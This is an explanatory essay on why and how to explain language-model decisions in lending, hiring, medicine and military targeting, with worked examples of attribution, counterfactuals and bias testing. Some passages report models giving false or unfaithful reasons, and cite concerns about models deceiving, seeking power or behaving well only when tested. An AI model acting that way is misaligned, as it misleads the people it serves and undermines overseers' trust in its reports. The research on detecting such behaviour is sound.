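# Why explain the decisions of language models? Justification, control, improvement and scientific discovery

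## What does it mean to explain a language model's decision, and who asks for it?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given instructions, it can answer questions, judge a case or act as an agent. Employers and armed forces already use AI systems of this kind in decisions with serious consequences, and researchers are testing language models on loans and medical cases. Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and usable account of why a system produced an output. Some authors use interpretability as a synonym, but in its narrower sense it means the study of a model's internal workings.

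People wanted explanations of AI decisions before language models existed. Earlier AI programs often used explicit rules, and a person could follow the chain of rules from the facts of a case to the decision. But a researcher interviewed by Polytechnique Insights points out that with enough formulas or a large enough decision tree, the chain becomes too long to follow. Neural networks are far harder to explain because they learn from data and contain no written rules.

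### From an application to a decision

Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application and tells it to answer "approve" or "refuse". A hospital could similarly give it a patient record and ask whether to admit the patient. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers of arithmetic.

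Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out its central step. From each token's list the network computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into tables Q, K and V, they combine as

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ scores how well each token's query matches every key. The softmax function turns those scores into shares that add up to one, and each token's new list is a mixture of the values in those shares. In this way the numbers for "payment" can take in something from "late", and a later token can take in something from both.

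After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If "refuse" gets 0.8 and "approve" gets 0.2, the software may pick the more likely word or draw at random with those odds. With a random draw, the same application can get a different decision on a second run. Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and the network computes the answer from both that text and the application.

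Nothing in this process can be read as a reason for the decision. The code specifies the same multiplications and additions for every applicant, and no line in it mentions late payments. Models differ in their weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies, and a model typically has billions of them. Developers choose the design and the training data, but a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them to improve the predictions. A single weight has no label and contributes to many unrelated outputs.

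In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes two ways a model can be a black box. An observer may have no access to its internals, or may have access but find them too complex to understand. A bank that rents a model from an AI company usually faces both problems, and even the company that built the model faces the second.

### Four purposes

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a survey of research on explainable AI, lists four purposes for explaining a system: to justify its results, to control it, to improve it and to discover something new. The survey was published before language models were widely used, but the four purposes apply to them with little change.

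| Purpose | Typical asker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A person whom a bank has refused a loan | Wants to know the grounds, and whether they are true and acceptable |
| Control | A bank's risk officer, or an outside auditor | Wants to find out whether the model marks down certain districts, and when to overrule it |
| Improvement | The model's developer | Wants to know why the model misjudges people with irregular incomes, so as to correct the training data |
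| Discovery | A medical researcher | Wants to know which pattern in patient records allows a model to predict an illness |

People affected by a decision want explanations for several reasons. In the interviews behind *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants wanted them to detect errors and to expose discrimination in job application screening. Some cared most about what to do next, and one American was frustrated that nobody could say how to raise their low credit score. Others saw an explanation as a sign of respect. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the person affected, who may ask "Am I being treated fairly?", with the system's builder, who asks whether it is working as intended.

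Authors disagree about what justification is for. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) describes the aim of justification as making a decision more credible and winning the trust of users and the people it affects. On that account, it is enough to connect the model's inputs to its outputs, without knowing its components. But a false explanation can also win trust. If justification means giving acceptable and true reasons to someone entitled to them, trust is at most a by-product.

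Improving a model requires a more detailed explanation. The same review lists the faults a developer may be looking for: unbalanced training data, a badly designed internal part, or a model that relies too heavily on particular features. People who seek explanations for scientific discovery are curious about the world and only incidentally about the model. The researcher in Polytechnique Insights compares this with aspirin, which people took for a long time without knowing how it worked. Discovering the mechanism didn't change how aspirin was used, but it helped in developing new things.

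Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* reports a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods, based on interviews with roughly 30 people. Most deployments served the organisations' own engineers, who used explanations as sanity checks and to catch spurious correlations. Interviewees said that privacy risks and the difficulty of supplying good information in real time made it hard to give explanations to end users. The study predates today's language models, so it is evidence about how organisations explained earlier systems.

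### One refused loan, explained four ways

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) uses the working definition that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Several different things can answer the same why-question, and an invented example shows how they differ. An applicant asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. The application lists an income of 2,400 euros a month, two late payments in the past year and a postcode in a poor district. The language model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80, and the bank refuses the loan.

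A **self-explanation** is any account the model gives, in words, of why it answered as it did. Here the model might write that two late payments and a modest income make repayment uncertain. A self-explanation can be a chain of thought or an answer to a follow-up question. Anyone can read it, and the bank can get one at almost no cost and without access to the model's weights.

**Feature attribution** gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of this one case. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It compares the output with and without a given fact, for every order in which the facts could come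 in, and takes the average. ("Without" usually means that the method fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results.)

Suppose the probability of "refuse" is 0.20 when the method withholds both the late payments and the postcode, 0.50 with the late payments alone, 0.30 with the postcode alone and 0.80 with both. Suppose also that the income never changes the probability. The late payments add 0.30 if the method includes them first and 0.50 if it includes them after the postcode, so their score is the average, 0.40. The postcode adds 0.10 or 0.30, which averages to 0.20, and the income scores zero. The scores add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.20 and 0.80.

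A **counterfactual explanation** has the form "had this input been different in this way, the decision would have been different". In Räz's formal version, F is the model's decision rule, with 0 for refusal and 1 for approval, and x is this applicant's data, so F(x) = 0. The task is to find the data x′ closest to x, by some measure of distance, for which F(x′) = 1. The answer might be that the bank would have approved the applicant with no late payments, or with a postcode across the river. Which of these is closest depends on the distance measure, which somebody has to choose. The answer also leaves out how the model treats applicants very different from this one, which Räz sees as the trade-off for asking a focused question.

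A **mechanistic account** describes the steps inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those steps from the network's weights and its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce while processing an input. In the loan case, a researcher might find that a middle layer turns the postcode into a signal for the district's wealth, and that later layers use this signal to raise the probability of "refuse". To test the account, the researcher would alter the signal during the computation and see whether the probability falls. This requires access to the model's internals and considerable expert work.

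An applicant is unlikely to ask for a mechanistic account. But Räz warns against concluding that the model's inner workings are irrelevant to applicants, because someone who has examined them may give a better answer even to an applicant who only wants to know how the decision came about.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the output. It is plausible if it sounds convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In the loan case the self-explanation is plausible, since a loan officer would expect late payments and a modest income as reasons for refusal. It is only partly faithful, because it cites the income, which had no effect, and leaves out the postcode, which accounted for a third of the rise in the probability of refusal.

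An explanation can also be accurate but unconvincing. A complete printout of the activations would include everything the network computed, but it would convince nobody. With language models, the greater worry is a fluent explanation that is wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit, argues that fluency makes an ungrounded rationale more persuasive than the correct one. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether a model's output follows from the chain of thought shown with it. Models have also given false reasons in experiments.

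An explanation can also be faithful without justifying the decision. The postcode helped to cause the refusal, so a faithful explanation has to mention it, but few people would accept it as a good reason to refuse anyone a loan. Philosophers disagree about how far the word "reason" applies to models. Some, including Zerilli, hold that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. Graff rejects that view in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. A table of attribution scores shows what influenced the output, but somebody still has to judge whether it should have.

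Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a bank's refusal of one applicant. A global explanation accounts for the behaviour of the whole model, such as how it treats postcodes across all applicants. According to Mittelstadt, a person can grasp a whole model at once only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions between them. People can study larger models only piece by piece, at best, and a simplified imitation such as LIME's holds only for the subset of cases it was fitted to. The organisations in the study that Brookings describes relied mostly on local methods and found global ones much harder to put into practice. Local explanations suit the refused applicant but are less useful to an auditor, because one refusal cannot show whether the bank disadvantages a whole district.

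### Where language models take part in serious decisions

Reports about "AI" in hiring or lending often fail to distinguish between two kinds of system. An older scoring model takes a fixed set of fields, such as income, debts and years in the job, and returns a number. It cannot process a cover letter or produce an explanation of its score. A language model takes and returns free text, so the wording of a résumé or of the bank's instructions can affect the outcome, and it will produce an explanation of its decision on request. Many workplaces use both kinds together.

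Credit is the clearest example of the mixture. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that gradient-boosted trees, scoring models built from many small decision trees, dominate the benchmarks for credit risk, and that SHAP or LIME is now close to the default way to explain them. These methods produce a column of signed numbers, which neither a loan officer nor an applicant can do much with. Researchers therefore propose having a language model, which plays no part in the credit decision, turn the numbers into a prose explanation.

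*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the arrangement on data from the lender LendingClub, using GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have all since been superseded. The models reliably reproduced the reference ranking of the factors under controlled prompts, but the match was limited when they had to generate explanations on their own.

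AlMarri (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had language models make the decision itself by predicting loan defaults without any training on the task. The models identified important risk indicators, but they weighted the factors quite differently from LightGBM, a standard scoring model, and their self-explanations often disagreed with the SHAP scores. Both experiments used real loan data, but neither shows that a bank lets a language model decide. For now, an applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan is more likely to be asking about a scoring model's decision, though a language model may have written the explanation.

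AI is now common in hiring. More than half of the organisations surveyed by the Society for Human Resource Management used it to recruit in 2025, according to CNN's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* (2025). In 2026, the hiring platform Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Ireland. Of these, 41% already used AI to conduct early interviews, and the survey suggested that 63% would do so the following year, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). The same research found that 79% used AI somewhere in the hiring process, typically to filter applications, according to TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*.

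Greenhouse sells hiring software, and its survey does not separate language models from other AI. A system that conducts spoken interviews very probably contains a language model, but one that filters applicants by qualifications may not.

Sources differ on how often the software itself rejects applicants. The Irish Times writes that AI filtering now rejects the vast majority of applications. But Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026) cites a study in which 92% of 25 American recruiters said that their systems did not automatically reject résumés for content, formatting or design. Such systems may instead use screening questions about eligibility, or rank and score the applicants. The sample is small, and a low ranking can have the same effect on an applicant as a rejection. Greenhouse counted an average of 244 applications per opening in 2025.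 If a recruiter reads only the top 30, the applicant ranked 200th loses the job because of the ranking, but has no automated refusal to ask about. In an earlier Greenhouse survey, 26% of Irish jobseekers said they had left, or would leave, a hiring process that did not make clear how it used AI or what the AI screened for.

In medicine, the evidence on explanation comes mainly from research and from systems that are not language models. Atakishiyev and colleagues chose healthcare as one of two safety-critical fields for their experiments on language models' explanations. The researcher in Polytechnique Insights worked with radiologists on software that measures the corpus callosum, a bundle of nerve fibres in the brain, in premature babies. The radiologists would not trust the software until they could see which region of the image it had recognised and where it had measured. Doctors also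 wanted to check results before anything went into a patient's record.

Public authorities also use algorithms to make decisions, and some well-known disputes over these decisions involve systems far simpler than a language model. In England, as Brookings recounts, students learned that a simple formula had set their grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They protested because they understood how the formula worked. People who claim a public benefit are in a similar position, since they cannot apply elsewhere. If an authority replaced the formula with a language model, claimants would have the same grievance but less chance of discovering it.

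In the gravest reported case, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while UN and Iranian officials have put it at 168 or more. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Maven contained Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

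The causes are in dispute. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that human analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. Reports in September on the Pentagon's inquiry gave AI a larger role. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account, says an analyst noted changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. It also lists compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI as factors, but stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself.

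Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* adds that military staff apparently expected Maven to spot stale intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts agree that the database was wrong but differ over who or what should have noticed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

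If Maven did rank the site, a perfectly faithful explanation might have been that the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A faithful explanation correctly identifies what caused an output, but the input it cites can still be false, as that listing was. A drafted legal justification would not show why the software had ranked a target where it did.

Anthropic could not supply the missing account. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* (Manson and Chang) reports the interview at length. In it, Amodei said "We don't have access" and defended the principle that a human makes the final decision. Anthropic did not know what the military had asked Claude or what Claude had answered, and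 without those records no method of explanation can be applied. Mittelstadt calls keeping the data an investigator needs to reconstruct what a system did "traceability". Its absence here has little to do with the difficulty of interpreting a model's weights.

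## Is good test performance enough to trust a language model with a serious decision?

A bank could test a model instead of asking it to explain its decisions. It could run the model on several thousand old loan applications, compare the answers with what the borrowers went on to do, and find almost no mistakes. Some philosophers argue that a good enough record makes explanation unnecessary. They point out that medicine relies on treatments nobody fully understands, that other methods can deliver most of what people want from explanations, and that human decisions are hard to explain too. Others add that people affected by a decision need a justification for it, which can be given without understanding the model.

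### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that hospitals should choose algorithms, like drugs, by their measured results. Clinical trials can show that a drug helps patients without showing how. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, for example, although it is still uncertain why it works, and London sees nothing irresponsible in that. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews this argument and several related ones and finds none of them persuasive.

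A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London also points out that if a hospital picks a simpler, less accurate program because its staff can follow the reasoning, it will miss some diseases that the more accurate one would have found.

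Buijsman objects that an algorithm which makes a diagnosis has the doctor's role, not the drug's. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still say that they prescribed it because the patient had certain symptoms and the drug had helped similar patients. He also thinks the harm done by treatments based on bad theories suggests that the grounds for a decision matter. But he concedes that people may trust doctors more for their past success than for the reasons they give. If so, a good record might be enough to trust a model too.

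The record London has in mind is much more than a high score. Regulators would approve a system only for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers would test it on data from several places and compare it with ordinary care in trials on new patients, and hospitals would keep checking it as treatment changed. AlMarri's experiment on predicting loan defaults would fall well short of this because it used existing loan data. Old records can contain a dangerous pattern, and a test on more records of the same kind would only confirm it. One model, for example, learned from such records to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sees this problem as one of two reasons to worry about opaque models in medicine, since opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model will work in new settings. The other is that opacity can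 make it harder for clinicians who use the model to make good decisions.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model handles 3,000 test cases without a single failure. Let p be its true failure rate, and assume that the cases are independent of one another and representative of those the model will meet in use. The probability of a clean run is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which shrinks quickly as p grows. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at the usual 95% confidence level:

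(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The true failure rate may be zero, but it could also be about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million decisions. Statisticians estimate this upper bound with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/n when n tests produce no failures.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million decisions |
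|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the alternative. If loan officers get 2% of applications wrong, 3,000 tests without an error are strong evidence that the model does better. They are much weaker evidence about small groups. If 2% of applicants have irregular incomes, only about 60 of the test cases will come from this group, so the bound on its error rate is close to 5%.

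The bound also assumes that the test cases are independent and representative. Testers might produce 3,000 cases by writing ten versions of each of 300 applications. If the model treats all ten versions alike, they have effectively run only 300 tests, and the bound is 1%. Representative cases are hard to guarantee because conditions change. A model tested on applications from a boom may be used on very different ones in a recession, and the bound doesn't cover those.

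Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have. Some wrongful refusals will therefore not show up as mistakes in its records.

Even a well-designed test can miss rare faults. If a harmless phrase always made the model refuse a loan and appeared in one application in 10,000, there would be a 74% chance that a random sample of 3,000 applications didn't contain it. Yet over a million decisions, the fault would wrongly deny loans to about 100 people. An analyst who knew that the model reacted to the phrase could find the fault with a handful of tests, by adding the phrase to applications and removing it. An explanation can therefore help testers decide what to test, but it can't replace the tests, because knowing why the model refused one applicant doesn't establish how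 often it goes wrong.

### Reaching the same aims by other means

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan considered why people ask for explanations. One reason is to know whether to believe a model's output. Here Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Another reason is to prevent discrimination. For that she would examine the training data, compare outcomes between groups and run the model on artificial cases.

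When a model agrees or disagrees with a doctor, Krishnan thinks it helps to know which indicators each of them used. If they reached the same conclusion from different indicators, each supports the other. Testers can find out which indicators a model tracks without following its calculations. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, Krishnan describes interpretability as "one tool among many" against discrimination. She allows that scientific discovery may be an exception, and that the public may refuse to accept opaque models in some settings.

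Buijsman replies that a good average record doesn't show whether to trust the model in a particular case. Software can flag an application as unusual, but it can't determine whether the model handled that application sensibly. If a doctor and a model use the same indicators and reach different conclusions, a list of those indicators won't settle the disagreement. Two doctors in that position would ask each other for their reasons. Checks for discrimination also find only what somebody thought to check, and simple tests have missed biases in hiring.

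All this assumes that people catch more mistakes when they know the reasons for an output. Buijsman suspects that whether they do is partly an empirical question. Krishnan's methods also come close to explanation. If a tester changes the postcode on an application and a refusal becomes an approval, the tester has found a counterfactual explanation without looking at the model's weights. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger against demanding access to a model's inner workings than against explanation in general.

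Two other critics, Durán and Jongsma, doubt that explanation tools can make a model transparent. A heatmap may show which parts of a scan influenced a diagnosis, but a doctor needs a reason to trust the heatmap. If that reason comes from another tool, the doctor needs a reason to trust that tool too, and so on. Buijsman doesn't think this regress is unavoidable, because some explanations correctly describe at least part of what a model does. For example, a counterfactual describes how the output would differ if the input were changed, and anyone who can run the model can check it by making the change and running the model again.

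### Are people any easier to explain?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent other people are. A recruiter who acts on a hunch can always give a reason afterwards, but it may not be what prompted the decision. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think that people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

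Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations, but they prefer the kind people give of one another's behaviour to accounts of a system's "architectural innards". These explanations describe behaviour as if it came from beliefs and goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. An example would be "It took the late payments as a sign of risk".

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them. Hill rejects the second premise, arguing that human minds are opaque in a stable way that varies little between people, whereas AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals. People know the usual forms of human prejudice, but a model may discriminate in ways nobody has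 seen before. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal so strangely that it destroys humanity, which no human decision-maker would do.

Hill offers no measurements, and the comparison does not favour people in every respect. A bank can give its model a thousand slightly different versions of the same application, which it can't do with a loan officer. But a fault in the model can affect every applicant, while a prejudiced officer affects only the applications they handle.

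In a later paper, Zerilli argues that an explanation in everyday terms is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, as long as the explanation can track the system's behaviour. Language models make this condition harder to check because they produce everyday reasons so easily. In the loan example, the model cited the applicant's modest income, but this had no effect on the refusal, so the explanation would not help anyone predict the model's decision on the next applicant.

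### Is a justification enough?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a reliable model without understanding it, provided its decisions are justifiable. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he fears he has an infectious disease and wants the blood service to test him. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because donating puts patients at risk and he could have gone to his doctor. They observe that appeal courts usually assess the reasons a trial judge gave rather than what really moved the judge.

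On this view, a patient called Tom who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear why it is right that others come first, based on factors such as need, likely success and expected years of life, rather than receive a table of SHAP scores. Babic and colleagues imagine a list on which 50 older white patients in poor health fill the top places and 50 younger, healthy black patients fill the rest. Tom, one of the black patients, is 57th, and it is hard to see what could justify that.

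Some justifications depend on how the model reached its decision. Babic and colleagues accept that a society may want race never to enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. A racially balanced list would not prove that the model had ignored race, because it might have favoured one group in some cases and the other group elsewhere. Somebody would have to find out what influenced the model. Babic and colleagues also describe a fair and fully transparent system with one absurd rule, which penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system need not lead to trust, but without transparency nobody would have known to distrust it. They concede, too, that an appeal court would care if the judge had taken a bribe.

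*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people can have a claim to an explanation even when the decision is right. The paper begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is charged with and so can neither defend himself nor change his conduct. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan one's actions around their rules and hold them to account. This ability matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot avoid. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., saw colleagues lose their jobs after a model scored them poorly, and nobody could explain the scores. Without an explanation, even accurate scores would not have helped a teacher improve the following year.

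Vredenburgh demands a fairly modest explanation that includes an outline of the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and general facts about what people can do to satisfy them, with free experts to help. It doesn't usually include the motives behind an individual decision. For instance, an Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year, and it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once the general method was public, people could correct their debts without knowing exactly how the program had handled their own case.

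A language model's rules are much harder to state. A bank can publish the instructions it gave the model, but an instruction to ignore postcodes doesn't prove that the model ignores them. Vredenburgh suggests that a simpler imitation with explicit rules can explain a complex algorithm, but accepts that some imitations will be inaccurate. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or denies them something they are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give them no chance to understand how to comply.

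Other philosophers reject a right to an explanation or would limit it severely. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks that the explanations people want are hard or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Checking outcomes can show that a bank treats a whole district unfairly, but it does little to help an applicant who wants to know how to qualify next time.

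### What a language model changes

London, Krishnan, and Zerilli and colleagues wrote before language models were widely used. Testers can vary each of a scoring model's fixed inputs in turn, but they can't list every letter that a loan applicant might write. The bank therefore can't be sure that its test letters resemble the ones it will receive next year. It needs more tests, and an explanation is also more useful, because knowing what the language model responds to in a letter would help testers choose the right cases.

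The same language model may summarise contracts for one department and judge loan applications for another. Its good results on contracts are poor evidence that it will judge loan applications well. This is a reason to test each use separately, as London recommends for medicine, but it adds little to the case for explanation.

The frequent replacement of models is also mainly a reason to test more. Lithium hasn't changed in fifty years, but newer versions have already replaced all three models that Geng and colleagues tested on loan data. If one version passes a test without failures, we can't use that result to put a limit on the next version's failure rate. Frequent replacement can even weaken the case for a mechanistic account, because the account may be out of date by the time experts finish it.

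If a supplier keeps its model's weights secret, a bank in practice has to rely on tests. It could still ask the supplier to let independent experts inspect the model, or choose a model with open weights. Secrecy makes some explanations harder to get, but the bank may still need them.

A language model can give fluent reasons for its decisions on demand, but a test that scores only the decisions doesn't check those reasons. A model could decide 3,000 cases correctly while giving false reasons in many of them. Applicants may change their plans because of these explanations, and staff may rely on them when deciding whether to intervene. Since people will receive explanations anyway, somebody has to check whether they are faithful to how the model reached its decisions.

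*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives a further reason to look inside models, especially the most capable ones. It warns that training could give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, without anyone having intended it. The essay compares judging this from a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may produce informative answers but not reliable ones. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the test cases do not represent real use, and adding more of them will not help.

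Amodei saw interpretability research as urgent because he expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while interpretability might need five to ten years to become a dependable way to diagnose problems in advanced models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei called for more research, for rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and for export controls on chips, which might give democratic countries time to finish the work.

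As evidence of progress, the essay describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, which made their task easier than checking a model that may have none. Amodei also acknowledges a commercial interest, since Anthropic hoped that interpretability would give it an advantage in industries that value explanations. For a bank, ordinary errors are probably a more pressing worry than deception. The argument is stronger for models that act on their own over long periods.

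### Using a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such decisions should use models people can read instead of opaque ones, however good the opaque models' record. Rudin doubts that a simpler imitation can explain an opaque model. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell whether theirs is one of them. This objection applies to methods such as LIME, but not to a counterfactual that somebody has checked on the model itself.

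Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. If people enter 1% of the values incorrectly, the chance of at least one error on a form is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that a computer found in the data. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

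The three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can see at once that the rules count being male against a young defendant, and can object. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by using its models' results to find and correct errors in the data, and the most accurate models it found were simple. The claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning, which does not include text such as a loan applicant's letter.

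Babic and colleagues favour readable models where they work, but doubt that these can replace large models for text, and note that some tasks may have no equally good simple model. Buijsman's reply to the philosopher Scott Robbins helps to show why. Robbins argued that people who know which considerations are acceptable in a decision could program them into a computer directly, without machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down rules for making it. Most people can recognise a cat, but few could define one precisely enough for a computer, and the same is probably true of a convincing cover letter.

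One response is to make language models themselves more readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys designs for this, such as models whose internal parts correspond to human concepts or models made of separate modules. Such a model could be easier to inspect, but it would still be much more complicated than three rules that a judge can apply by hand. Language models could also help build simple models for people to use, as in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026).

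A bank could also use a language model only to read the applicant's letter and fill in a form with details such as two late payments, a temporary contract and three months of illness. A short published rule would then make the decision. Rudin's grid project took a broadly similar approach, since its raw material included free-text repair tickets and its best models used a few meaningful features. Applicants could compare the form with their own letters and read the rule without needing to understand the language model. However, the rule would ignore anything the form has no field for. The language model could also misread some people's letters more often than others', so the bank would have to test how well it fills in the form for different groups of applicants.

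## Does a language model state its real reasons?

If a language model itself judges the bank's loan applications, it gives its decision and its reasons in the same reply. In our example, those reasons left out the postcode, even though it affected the decision. Nobody could discover that effect by reading the reply. To find it, somebody has to change the postcode in the application and run the model again.

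Testers change one fact in the model's input, such as a postcode, and leave everything else the same. If the decision changes but the model doesn't give that fact as a reason, its explanation is unfaithful.

One changed decision is weak evidence, because a model's answers also vary by chance. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) puts the rate of such chance changes at 1% to 5% for multiple-choice questions. Testers therefore need many pairs of inputs, and a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether the chain of thought uses the fact as a reason or merely repeats it.

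### Biases that models leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this kind of test on decisions much like the bank's to look for unverbalized biases. They count a factor as an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts the model's decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

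For the first condition they use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. Suppose that testers write two versions of 1,000 loan applications, one with a postcode in a rich district and one with a postcode in a poor district, and get these invented results:

| | Approved with poor postcode | Refused with poor postcode |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with rich postcode** | 620 | 40 |
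| **Refused with rich postcode** | 15 | 325 |

In 945 pairs the postcode makes no difference to the decision, and the test ignores them. If the other 55 changes were accidents, about half should go each way. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even:

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 tries. The model approves 660 applications with the rich postcode and 635 with the poor one, a net shift of 2.5 percentage points. The postcode would meet the definition of an unverbalized bias if the model cited it in only 7 of the 55 pairs, but not if the model cited it in 20, even though the bias would be just as large.

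Testers who try many factors will find some apparent effects by luck, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. The invented result has a probability of about 0.075%. It would pass if the testers had tried 50 factors (a threshold of 0.1%) but not 100 (0.05%).

Even a clear result doesn't identify the people who lost a loan because of their postcode. Some of the 40 changes are probably due to chance, given the 15 in the other direction.

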